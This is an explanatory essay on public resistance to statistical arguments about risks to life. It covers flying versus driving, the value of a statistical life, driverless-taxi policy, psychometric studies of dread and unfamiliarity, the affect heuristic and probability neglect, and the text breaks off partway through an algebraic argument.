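# Why people resist statistical arguments about risks to human life

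## What a statistical argument about lives says

A statistical argument about risks to human life is a case for accepting an option because it leads to fewer expected deaths or injuries. Governments use such arguments to support road barriers and clean-air rules, and the makers of driverless cars use them to support their cars. Many people are unpersuaded and stay with the option that has the higher death toll, and some think less of whoever cited the figures. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have tried to explain this resistance, but they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

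Travel is an easy case. In the United States in 2023, 0.003 air passengers died for every 100 million miles that passengers flew, according to USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* The rate for people in cars and trucks was 0.53, roughly two hundred times as high. The gap is wider for airliners alone, because most of the people who died in American air travel between 2003 and 2023 were aboard small on-demand air taxis. The National Academies' *Critical Issues in Transportation for 2024 and Beyond* (2024) compares cars with scheduled airlines only and gives a ratio of 595 over ten years.

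By that measure, a traveller who can choose should fly. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, some Americans seem to have driven instead. The psychologist Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, found that Americans flew less and that traffic on interstate highways rose for a year. It is harder to say how many people died as a result. In 2004 Gigerenzer had argued that the extra driving killed more people than died on the four hijacked flights, but a critique, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, judged the design of that study unfit to test the claim. Even if flights fell while driving and road deaths rose in the same months, national totals can't show that the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown.

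### Counting deaths

The usual way to compare such options is by expected deaths, which is the number of people exposed multiplied by each one's chance of dying. Suppose a million people must each travel 1,000 miles. At the 2023 rates, each of them has about 5.3 chances in a million of dying if they go by car and about 0.03 in a million if they fly. Multiplying by a million travellers gives 5.3 expected deaths by car and 0.03 by plane. The 0.03 is an average, equivalent to roughly one death for every thirty-three groups of a million flyers.

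The expected number of deaths doesn't show whether many people would die at once. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people and a certainty of killing one both amount to one expected death. Comparisons of death rates also depend on the unit used. A jet travels perhaps eight times as fast as a car on the highway, so comparing deaths per hour instead of per mile would shrink the safety advantage of flying about eightfold, though it would still be large.

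A difference between two risks can be stated as a relative change, which is the change as a share of the starting risk, or as an absolute change, which is one risk minus the other. For the traveller with 1,000 miles to go, flying cuts the risk of death by more than 99% in relative terms and by about 5 in a million in absolute terms. Both figures are correct, but someone who hears only one can easily be misled.

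The same thing happens with national figures. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* put American road deaths in the first half of 2026 at 1.12 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.16 a year earlier. (This rate isn't comparable with the 0.53 above. It counts all motor-vehicle deaths and divides them by the miles vehicles drove, while the 0.53 counts only deaths of people in cars and trucks and divides them by the miles those people travelled.) The relative drop is 3.4%, and the absolute drop is one death per 2.5 billion miles. No driver could notice that change, but the country had an estimated 386 fewer deaths than in the same six months of 2025.

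### From a death to a chance of death

Nobody can say who those 386 people are. The economist Thomas Schelling built his 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", on this point. He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live a little longer, and predicted that strangers would send her many small donations. He also imagined a state whose hospitals decline without a sales tax, causing a barely visible rise in preventable deaths, and expected few people to cry over those deaths or donate money. The essay was about the second kind of death, which its opening describes as "not a particular death, but a statistical death" (quoted in Hammitt and Treich, 2007, *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*).

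A statistical life is one expected death spread over many people, when no one can know in advance who will die. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) gives the example of a city of one million people where cleaner air lowers each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000. The city can expect to save two lives.

Schelling proposed valuing the policy by what residents would pay to reduce their own risk. If 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death from a hazard, removing it prevents one expected death. If each would pay $100 to remove it, the group would pay $10 million. This amount is the value of a statistical life, which is what a group would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Dividing one person's $100 by the 1 in 100,000 risk gives the same figure.

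The older method was to put a value on lives. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* compares the two methods for a programme that should save ten lives among 100,000 people. Schelling's method values the programme at what those 100,000 people would pay to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. The older method multiplies ten by the average value of a life, often based on lifetime earnings. Measured by earnings, a retired person's life would have almost no value. By the 1960s, Banzhaf writes, most economists were unhappy with the earnings measure because it ignores what people do outside the market and how much they care about staying alive.

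The problem had first come up in 1950, when analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, used a large computer model to choose the best mix of planes and atomic bombs for a strike on the Soviet Union. They had no way to quantify the lives of the crews, so they left them out, which in effect valued them at zero. The model's solution was a huge fleet of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, and the Air Force was furious. The RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer replied that planners should work out the most equipment they would give up to save a man and use that as his value, "cold-blooded as it may sound".

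Hirshleifer's figure came from the commanders. Schelling's student Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, also studied the pilots themselves, who accepted about $2,280 in extra pay for an added yearly chance of death between 0.00232 and 0.00464. Dividing the pay by the risk gives $491,000 to $983,000 per life. Carlson never did this division, apparently because a single pilot considers only the risk and doesn't need a price per life. Schelling connected the two by arguing that a public programme should be based on what its benefits are worth "to the people who may die".

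American agencies now use the result routinely. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version in force since March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase reflects growth in prices and real incomes. The current figure values a 1 in 100,000 risk of death at $142 per person.

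None of this puts a price on a known person. Someone who would pay $100 to escape a 1 in 100,000 chance of death has not agreed to die for $10 million. Hammitt and Treich stress that the method applies only where the changes in risk are small and similar across people, and a simple model of theirs shows why. Take a person with wealth *w* and a chance *p* of surviving the period, to whom money is worthless after death. The payment that would just persuade this person to accept an extra risk *x* is

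*C*(*x*) = *xw* / (*p* − *x*).

Setting *w* at $10 million and *p* at practically 1 reproduces the example, though for an unusually rich person. The payment for a risk of 1 in 100,000 is then about $100. For a risk of one in two it is $10 million, twice what simple scaling would suggest, and for a risk of nine in ten it is $90 million. As the risk *x* approaches *p*, the payment grows without limit.

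That curve leads to a puzzle about a building project that will kill one of its many workers. While nobody knows which worker will die, their demands for compensation add up to a finite sum, and the project may be worth it. Once the name is known, no sum is enough and the project is no longer worth it, although exactly one worker dies either way. In *Trying to value a life*, Broome concludes that economists have no right to value a risk of death in place of a death. *How to value a person's life* argues more bluntly that economists should have seen that compensation is a bad measure of value, and that they turned to risks to save the measure. Both works object to the money measure, but neither holds that a death must always rule out a project. Someone can share their objection and still think that two deaths are worse than one.

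### Five premises

Suppose a company tells a city that its driverless taxis kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, so the city should allow them. The full argument has five premises. Each is followed by an objection that might come up at a public meeting, from someone who rejects that premise and perhaps no others.

1. The figures are right, and the company has given them honestly. ("They counted their own crashes, on roads they picked themselves.")
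2. The figures capture what matters about the risk. ("When I'm driving I can at least brake. In that thing I just sit there.")
3. More lives count for proportionally more. ("You can't add people up like groceries.")
4. Lives may be weighed against each other and against cost. ("You have no business trading my daughter for somebody else's.")
5. It does not matter who or what causes a death. ("My neighbour making a mistake is one thing. A company's robot is another.")

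So the city should accept the option with fewer expected deaths.

The conclusion is hard to escape for anyone who accepts all five premises. But an objector needs to reject only one, and none of these objections involves an arithmetic error. Some have serious defenders. In *Should the Numbers Count*, the philosopher Taurek describes a drug supply that can save either one patient, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Most people think it obvious that we should save the five. Taurek denies this. He therefore rejects the idea that more lives count for more, so the question of whether they count in proportion to their number doesn't arise.

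How much the argument relies on each premise depends on the case. A traveller who flies instead of driving lowers their own risk, so nobody has to weigh one life against another, and the argument for flying rests mostly on the first two premises. With driverless taxis, the people who die may be different from those who would have died otherwise. Even if total deaths fall, a driverless taxi will kill someone who would have lived had the city kept its human drivers. The argument for the taxis therefore relies on all five premises, which is one reason why "but you're happy to fly" is a weaker reply to a worried resident than it sounds. More crash data, however good, bears mainly on premise 1.

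### Misunderstanding, disbelief and refusal

Misunderstanding explains some of the resistance to statistical arguments, though people who make these arguments tend to assume it explains all of it. The economist Trudy Ann Cameron wants her profession to drop the phrase "value of a statistical life" because, as Banzhaf reports, the public thinks it refers to the intrinsic worth of actual lives, while economists mean money and small risks. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value of a statistical life for elderly people because they had fewer years left, and retreated after an outcry that reached Congress. Some protesters may have thought the agency was putting a price on their older relatives, but others could have understood the method and found it demeaning. Experts also disagree about such adjustments. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed to double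 the adult figure for children, the economist Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach, in a comment quoted in the Federal Register (2026).

A person can also understand a figure and not believe it. This rejects premise 1, and it can be reasonable when the company that supplies the figure also gains from it. Most people in Los Angeles County are sceptical that driverless taxis are safe, according to a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents in the first half of 2026 (MyNewsLA, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a national survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, in which only about one in five trusted AI-powered transport to be more reliable.

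The same survey has some of the better evidence that people can accept a safety claim without thinking it settles the matter. Respondents who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely as the rest to trust the technology, and 72% of them would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who had never tried it. Yet three in four Americans wanted a way to take manual control and a say for their community, and riders and non-riders were equally likely to want these things. If the demand for control came only from doubts about the machine's reliability, it should be weaker among people who trust the machine more. The comparison is imperfect because riders chose to try a driverless taxi, and even someone who trusts a car may want a brake pedal in case that trust is misplaced.

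Polls that ask only about comfort are much harder to interpret. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars, but we can't tell from that figure whether they doubt the safety record or object to something else. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* is more informative. Most Londoners felt uncomfortable but tended to believe that driverless cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. That looks like belief without acceptance, though they may still think the cars are dangerous now. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years and more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. The most common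 worry was malfunction. A driver who gives that answer may think that malfunctions are frequent, which more data could correct, or may reject premise 5 by thinking that death by malfunction is worse than death by human error, whatever the crash rate.

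## Dread and unfamiliarity: why equal death rates are not judged equal

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from accident records how much risk people accept. He assumed that society had already arrived, through trial and error, at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If so, the death rates of established activities would show how much risk people accept for a given benefit, without anyone having to ask them. Researchers call this approach revealed preferences. It bears on premise 2, that the figures capture what matters about a risk, because if people accept very different death rates from two activities with the same benefit, something besides the death rate must matter to them.

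Starr thought people judge equal death rates differently depending on whether they choose the risk. He concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from hazards that others impose, such as food preservatives. He also concluded that the accepted risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit.

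Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed the same data and couldn't reproduce either result. Starr's curve for involuntary risks ran through four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had no figure for the benefit of natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily on the benefit axis. The best-fitting curve through the other three points rises with about the sixth power of the benefit, while the curve for voluntary activities rises with a power of 1.8. Curves that differ this much in steepness cross, so no single ratio separates voluntary from involuntary risk.

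The cube law had also drawn support from miners' pay, because accident rates seemed to rise with the cube of the wage. But miners are paid mostly for the work and only a little for the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work, the relationship became roughly a straight line.

The choice of accounting method could move electricity from one of Starr's curves to the other. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the utilities' output and got about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold cut in the benefit cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which equals Starr's gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

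Better data wouldn't have fixed Starr's method, because accident records show the actual risk, while people act on the risk they perceive, often with poor information. They also act for reasons unrelated to risk. Starr noticed that Americans took to cars as driving became safer, and he took the level at which the risk settled to be the level society judged acceptable. But while car travel grew about sevenfold, disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation. Someone who buys a first car because they can now afford one hasn't necessarily judged the risk of driving acceptable. Starr had qualified his results, though people who cited them often left the qualifications out.

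### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people about the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The respondents were members of the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and some of their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with the same 30 items and nearly the same wording, and reported the results in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). Their 75 respondents came from across the United States and answered online, which took about ninety minutes and paid $3.

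In both studies, one group judged the benefit of each item to society and another judged the risk of dying from it. Each person ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 20 meant twice as risky as the lowest item. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if it wasn't, how many times safer or riskier it should be. Last, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales. These are the 2013 averages for three of the items.

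| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Commercial aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Timing of harm | immediate | delayed | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Known to those exposed | precisely | not known | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Known to science | precisely | not known | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
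| Newness | new | old | 3.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Deaths at once | one at a time | large numbers | 6.0 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Gut reaction | calm | great dread | 5.3 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Outcome of a mishap | certainly not fatal | certainly fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

Many of these scales overlap. Respondents who called a hazard involuntary tended to call it uncontrollable too, and hazards that seemed obscure to the people exposed also seemed obscure to science. Factor analysis uses this overlap to replace the nine scales with fewer. It starts from the table of average ratings, 30 hazards by nine scales, and finds the weighted combination of scales that accounts for as much of the variation between hazards as possible. It then finds another combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what is left. Each scale's correlation with a factor is its loading, *l*, and the factor's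 share of the variation is

(*l*₁² + *l*₂² + … + *l*₉²) / 9.

In 2013 the two factors had sums of squares of 4.23 and 3.31, so they accounted for 47% and 37% of the variation. A third factor would have added only 6%.

Researchers name the factors by looking at which scales load heavily on them. The 47% factor is "unknown risk": hazards score high on it if their harm is delayed and people think of them as new and poorly understood. The 37% factor is "dread". A hazard high on dread is one that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, and that frightens them at gut level. Surveys with more scales have added an unfair spread of risks and benefits. (Confusingly, "dread" is also the usual name for the single scale about gut reactions.)

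Nuclear power scored very high on both factors in 1978. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk, but it still had the highest average ratings for gut-level dread and for the chance that a mishap would be fatal. Cars had fairly ordinary ratings. Respondents felt slightly less gut-level dread about them than about the average item, and some sense of control. They also rated driving as more voluntary than involuntary, whereas Starr had classed it as involuntary.

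People ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order in 2013 as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. The dread factor grew from 21% of the variation to 37%. This does not show that the public had become more fearful, because the average rating for gut-level dread was 2.85 in 1978 and 2.84 in 2013. The change was in which ratings overlapped. In 1978 the factor mostly reflected whether a mishap would be fatal, and by 2013 it also reflected control and choice. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small for a proper numerical comparison.

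Commercial aviation ranked second on the dread factor, but its average risk score was 34, compared with 50 for motor vehicles and 64 for nuclear power. Respondents dreaded flying more than driving but correctly judged driving to be deadlier. They greatly underestimated the difference, which is about two-hundredfold per mile and even larger in total deaths. The scale may partly explain this, because average scores ranged only from 17 to 77, so no hazard scored even five times as high as another.

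### From perceived risk to refusal

The 2013 results are much weaker for whether people accept a risk than for how great they think it is. In 1978 the items that people thought riskiest were also the ones they most wanted made safer, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too small to distinguish from zero. The two factors accounted for 60% of the variation in perceived risk but only 21% of the variation in acceptable risk. The separate effect of dread on acceptable risk was also indistinguishable from zero.

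Some of the answers are odd. People gave handguns the highest risk score and on average found that risk about acceptable, but they wanted skiing to be between 7 and 12 times safer. Americans may hold strong views about skiing, or the question may have been too confusing for the answers to be strong evidence. Respondents in both years may also have meant different things by "acceptable". Still, the claim that dread makes people reject a technology is based mainly on the older surveys.

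Unfamiliarity explains people's risk judgments less well than dread does. In 2013 the better-known hazards got higher risk scores, because people worried about hazards they understood, such as smoking and handguns. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, found little effect of unfamiliarity in an earlier and larger survey, in which 175 people had rated 90 hazards. Taken alone, newness and lack of choice were both associated with greater dread. Once the analysis also included threats to future generations, catastrophic potential and several other traits, both effects almost vanished. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that choice may stand in for fairness or personal benefit, which would mean that Starr misexplained the pattern he observed, even where he observed it correctly.

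All of this is poor evidence of how people react to new hazards. Fox-Glassman and Weber used a list of hazards from 1978, and the one people rated newest in 2013 was nuclear power, at 3.7 on a scale where 1 is new. If unfamiliarity matters most in a technology's first few years, their survey would have missed that effect.

Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that hazards with more expected deaths got higher scores for perceived risk, but that expected deaths had almost no connection with gut-level dread (the standardised coefficients were 0.37 and 0.05). They concluded that making a technology statistically safer might do little to reduce dread or win public support. However, they compared different hazards at one time, and dread of a single hazard might still fall as that hazard becomes safer. Commercial aviation became much safer between 1978 and 2013, and it moved further down on dread and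 unknown risk than any other form of transport, though Fox-Glassman and Weber can't show that the improved safety caused the shift.

### Experts and the public

*Rating the Risks*, an article by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, gives reasons to doubt that these patterns arise simply because lay people don't know how many people each hazard kills. They asked students, League members, members of a business and service club, and experts in risk assessment to rate the risk of the same 30 items, and found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of them. The experts' average risk scores correlated with those estimates at 0.92, compared with between 0.50 and 0.62 for the three lay groups. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the experts thought it much less risky and worried more about surgery, swimming and X-rays.

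Lay people do better when they are asked to estimate deaths instead of "risk". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 40 causes, after being told that car accidents killed 50,000. They mostly knew which causes killed many people and which killed few, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Some errors were large. For example, they thought that accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Their errors resembled the coverage in two newspapers, which ran about three times as many articles on accidents as on disease.

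Lay people have a rough idea of the death tolls, but they also consider other things when they judge risk. Average risk scores among League members and students could be predicted almost perfectly from their own estimates of deaths in a normal year, how much worse they expected a disastrous year to be, gut-level dread, and the likelihood that a mishap would kill. The expert scores showed no relationship to any of the nine scales. When an expert and a resident argue about whether a plant is "risky", they may mean different things by the word, and the resident may be rejecting premise 2 without disputing any of the figures.

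For nuclear power, respondents also disputed the figures. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a large official assessment from 1975, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in a given year. This is a disagreement over premise 1, and the experts' estimate was also open to question. The 3,300 excludes later cancer deaths, and a review committee for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was "certain" that the study had understated its margins of error but could not say by how much.

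To account for the fear of disasters, some analysts proposed counting *N* deaths in one accident as *N*ᵃ, with *a* greater than 1. If *a* is 2, a crash that kills 100 people counts as much as 10,000 separate deaths. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein doubted that any formula based on deaths alone would work. The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 killed nobody at the time, so the formula would count its immediate deaths as zero whatever the value of *a*. Experts expected few if any later cancers, yet the accident disrupted the whole nuclear industry. The three researchers' suggested explanation was that people treat an accident partly as a warning of trouble to come, so a minor failure in a system that nobody seems to understand can alarm them more than a fatal crash on a familiar road.

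In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argues that experts perceive risks much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. If he is right, a nuclear engineer is relaxed about reactors because of the job, and might be as uneasy as anyone else about food additives. The 0.92 correlation fits poorly with this view, but the experts in *Rating the Risks* assessed risks for a living and might well have taken "risk" to mean yearly deaths, as is usual in their profession.

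### What the averages hide

Sjöberg's larger complaint is that the two-factor account leaves most of the variation in perceived risk and in attitudes to policy unexplained. This is compatible with an analysis in which two factors account for 60% of perceived risk, because the 60% refers to averages.

Suppose that 20% of the variation in people's ratings of dread comes from agreement about the hazards and 80% is personal, and that the same goes for their ratings of risk. Suppose too that the agreed parts match perfectly and the personal parts are unrelated. Across individual answers, the two ratings then correlate at only 0.2, so one accounts for 4% of the variation in the other. Averaging over 75 people shrinks the personal part from 0.8 to 0.8/75, or about 0.011. The correlation between the averages is

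0.2 / (0.2 + 0.011) ≈ 0.95,

and dread now accounts for 90% of the variation in risk. Nobody has changed their mind. The 90% is a correct statement about hazards and would be a terrible guide to what any one person thinks.

Respondents disagreed a good deal. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fox-Glassman and Weber measured agreement about gut-level dread at 0.28. With 75 people, this means the rankings of two people picked at random would correlate at about 0.27. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge that averages probably make individual judgments look more consistent than they are. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* describes studies of individuals that found distinct types of people. Some saw certain activities as both risky and highly beneficial, while others assumed that anything beneficial must also be safe, a habit that researchers have tried to explain with the affect heuristic.

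The choice of scales also matters because a factor can reflect only what researchers thought to ask about. When the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people compare hazards directly, the results often differed from what the rating scales implied. For instance, people judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings were very different from theirs. Sjöberg adds that the usual surveys measure dread badly and that trust in the science matters more than trust in the people who manage the risk. Someone may completely trust the company managing a hazard and still reject its figures because they think scientists don't yet understand the hazard.

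Sjöberg's critique most weakens claims about individuals, such as the claim that a particular resident opposes a reactor because she dreads it. It weakens less the claim that some kinds of hazard worry the public more than their death tolls would predict, because that claim depends only on averages and the pattern has appeared in several samples decades apart. His doubts about novelty also agree with Gregory and Mendelsohn's results and with the 2013 survey, so unfamiliarity is the less well supported of the two factors.

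### Planes and cars after 11 September 2001

All of this evidence comes from questionnaires. The standard example from actual behaviour is the switch from planes to cars after 11 September 2001, which Gigerenzer attributed to dread of another hijacking. Fatal road crashes were above the average for previous years in each of the following twelve months, and he estimated that about 1,500 extra deaths occurred because people drove to avoid flying.

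At the 2023 death rate for people in cars and trucks, 1,500 deaths correspond to about 280 billion miles of extra travel, or roughly 1,000 miles for every American alive in 2001. Roads were deadlier in 2001, so fewer extra miles would have caused that many deaths, but even several hundred miles per person seems too much to attribute to avoided flights. Some of the excess deaths probably had other causes.

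The smaller claim, that some people drove because they were afraid to fly and that a few of them died, is much easier to believe. It fits the surveys, in which people dread flying more than driving even though they know driving kills more. But Gigerenzer, like Starr, inferred motives from national records. Some travellers may have switched to driving to avoid the new airport queues or to save money in a weak economy, and traffic counts can't distinguish them from people who were afraid to fly.

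## Feeling as a guide to risk, and the neglect of probability

In the 2013 survey of 30 hazards, people dreaded flying more than driving but judged driving to be deadlier, so fear must do more than make a risk look bigger. Psychologists have offered two accounts of how feelings shape reactions to risk. In the first, feelings change how large people think a risk is, so someone who dislikes a technology may disbelieve a correct figure about it (premise 1). In the second, people can believe the figure and still act on their fear, so they seem to an observer to reject premise 2, that the figures capture what matters.

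These accounts distinguish between dread, affect and fear, which everyday English does not clearly separate. In the surveys, dread is a property of a hazard. Affect is one person's feeling about a thing. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines it as a sense of "goodness" or "badness" that arises quickly and automatically, sometimes without the person being aware of it. Fear is an emotion that someone has at the moment of choosing. A person can rate nuclear power high on every dread scale and feel nothing in particular while living near a reactor, and someone who loves flying can still be terrified in turbulence.

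Only one of the nine scales in the 2013 survey asked about gut feeling, though researchers often treat survey dread as a measure of affect. Griffiths (2015) criticises this practice in *Judging dread*, a doctoral thesis, and tests the assumption on 1,838 people from 28 countries, who answered either neutrally or emotionally worded questions. Negative affect mattered mostly for the items on personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change estimates of how severe the consequences would be, and severity contributed most to the dread factor. Griffiths concludes that the factor is mainly an unemotional measure of severity, whereas Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, had taken it to be clearly emotional. A high dread score is poor evidence that anyone is afraid, although Griffiths may have underestimated the role of emotion because changing a questionnaire's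 wording provokes it only mildly.

### The affect heuristic

People tend to think that risky things are of little use and that useful things are safe. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that riskier activities probably tend to be more useful, because society would ban most activities that were both dangerous and useless. They explain the mistake by the affect heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of something by their overall feeling about it. People who like nuclear power, for example, judge its risk low and its benefit high.

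Another explanation is that people asked how risky something is might subtract its benefits before they answer, and so give a net figure. That takes thought, so Finucane and colleagues tested whether people still rated riskier things as less beneficial when they were hurried. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, and about half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Among the hurried students, those who thought alcohol riskier also tended to think it less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.71, compared with 0.07 among the others. The average correlation over all 23 items was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. But the correlation within each person's own ratings differed less, at −0.45 with the limit and −0.33 without it, and that difference was only borderline significant on a one-sided test.

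In the second, more direct experiment, about 220 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. One group read only that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high, and a fourth that the benefits were low. The low-risk text on nuclear power cited the industry's safety record and the federal regulators at every plant, and said that Three Mile Island had not harmed anyone's health. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, almost as large a change, although they had read nothing about benefits.

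Individual students' ratings were much less consistent than the averages. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. It used the original texts and excluded anyone who guessed the hypothesis. These are the average changes in the rating that each text did not address.

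| Text | Other rating | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The exception was the low-benefit text, which convinced people that the technologies were less beneficial but not that they were riskier. The same prediction failed for nuclear power and food preservatives in the original experiment. Efendić and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not stir much feeling. They also suggest that people may know that a technology with few benefits is unlikely to be very risky. If so, people would be reasoning, and fairly well, rather than relying on feeling.

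It is well established that information about a technology's risk changes how beneficial people think it is. It is much less clear that affect causes the change, because neither team measured affect. Efendić and colleagues point out that some readers may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case the two scales partly measure the same opinion. Whatever the cause, a resident's belief that driverless taxis are dangerous may not rest on any estimate of crashes. A leaflet about shorter journeys could shift that belief by half a point or more, even if the crash rate stayed the same.

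### When fear and judgment disagree

*Risk as Feelings* reviews clinical and physiological research as well as studies of choice. It begins by noting that theories of risky choice had mostly treated emotions as outcomes of a decision. A gambler, for instance, might expect to regret a loss and count that regret as a reason not to bet. Loewenstein and colleagues call these anticipated emotions and contrast them with anticipatory emotions, such as the fear or worry that someone feels while making the decision.

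They hypothesise that anticipatory emotions influence behaviour directly, alongside the person's judgment of what might happen and how likely it is. These emotions depend partly on things that aren't part of that judgment, such as how soon the danger is, and they respond differently to probability. Emotion and judgment can therefore diverge, and people then often act on the emotion. Many people with anxiety disorders know that they have little to fear. People without a disorder can also fear a plane crash they know is very unlikely, while worrying little about car accidents.

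This differs from the affect heuristic in a way that matters for statistical arguments. If the heuristic explains why a nervous traveller drives, the traveller thinks flying is dangerous, and a death rate might at least correct the mistake. If Loewenstein and colleagues are right, the traveller may be able to quote the death rate and still drive. The 2013 ratings of planes and cars fit this second account better. (The terms are confusing here, because Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, use "risk as feelings" for fast, intuitive reactions to danger in general and describe them with the affect heuristic.)

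Some people who refuse to fly aren't frightened when they decide. They expect to be anxious on the plane and want to avoid that, as Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect*. Six hours of terror harms the person who sits through it, and a count of expected deaths leaves that harm out. A traveller who drives for this reason may have weighed everything correctly and has a sound objection to premise 2. An observer who sees only the choice to drive can't tell this traveller from one whose fear overrode their judgment.

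### Shocks, kisses and cash

Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for how likely it is. He thinks it is strongest when the outcome arouses intense emotion. It differs from overestimating a probability, which people may do when examples come easily to mind. A correct figure could fix an overestimate, but someone who neglects probability may already know the figure and not use it.

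The standard demonstration is Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and to state the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Each person considered only one probability. Sunstein reports these median prices.

| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance | Second price divided by first |
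|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

When the outcome was almost certain, people would pay less to avoid the shock than to avoid losing $20, but when it was very unlikely, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss.

A little algebra shows why this is a problem for the usual theories. Suppose someone would pay *v* to avoid an outcome that was certain, and gives a probability *p* the weight *w*(*p*). For small sums, the price of avoiding the gamble is roughly *w*(*p*) × *v*. Dividing the price at 99% by the price at 1% gives

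*w*(0.99)*v* / *w*(0.01)*v* = *w*(0.99) / *w*(0.01).

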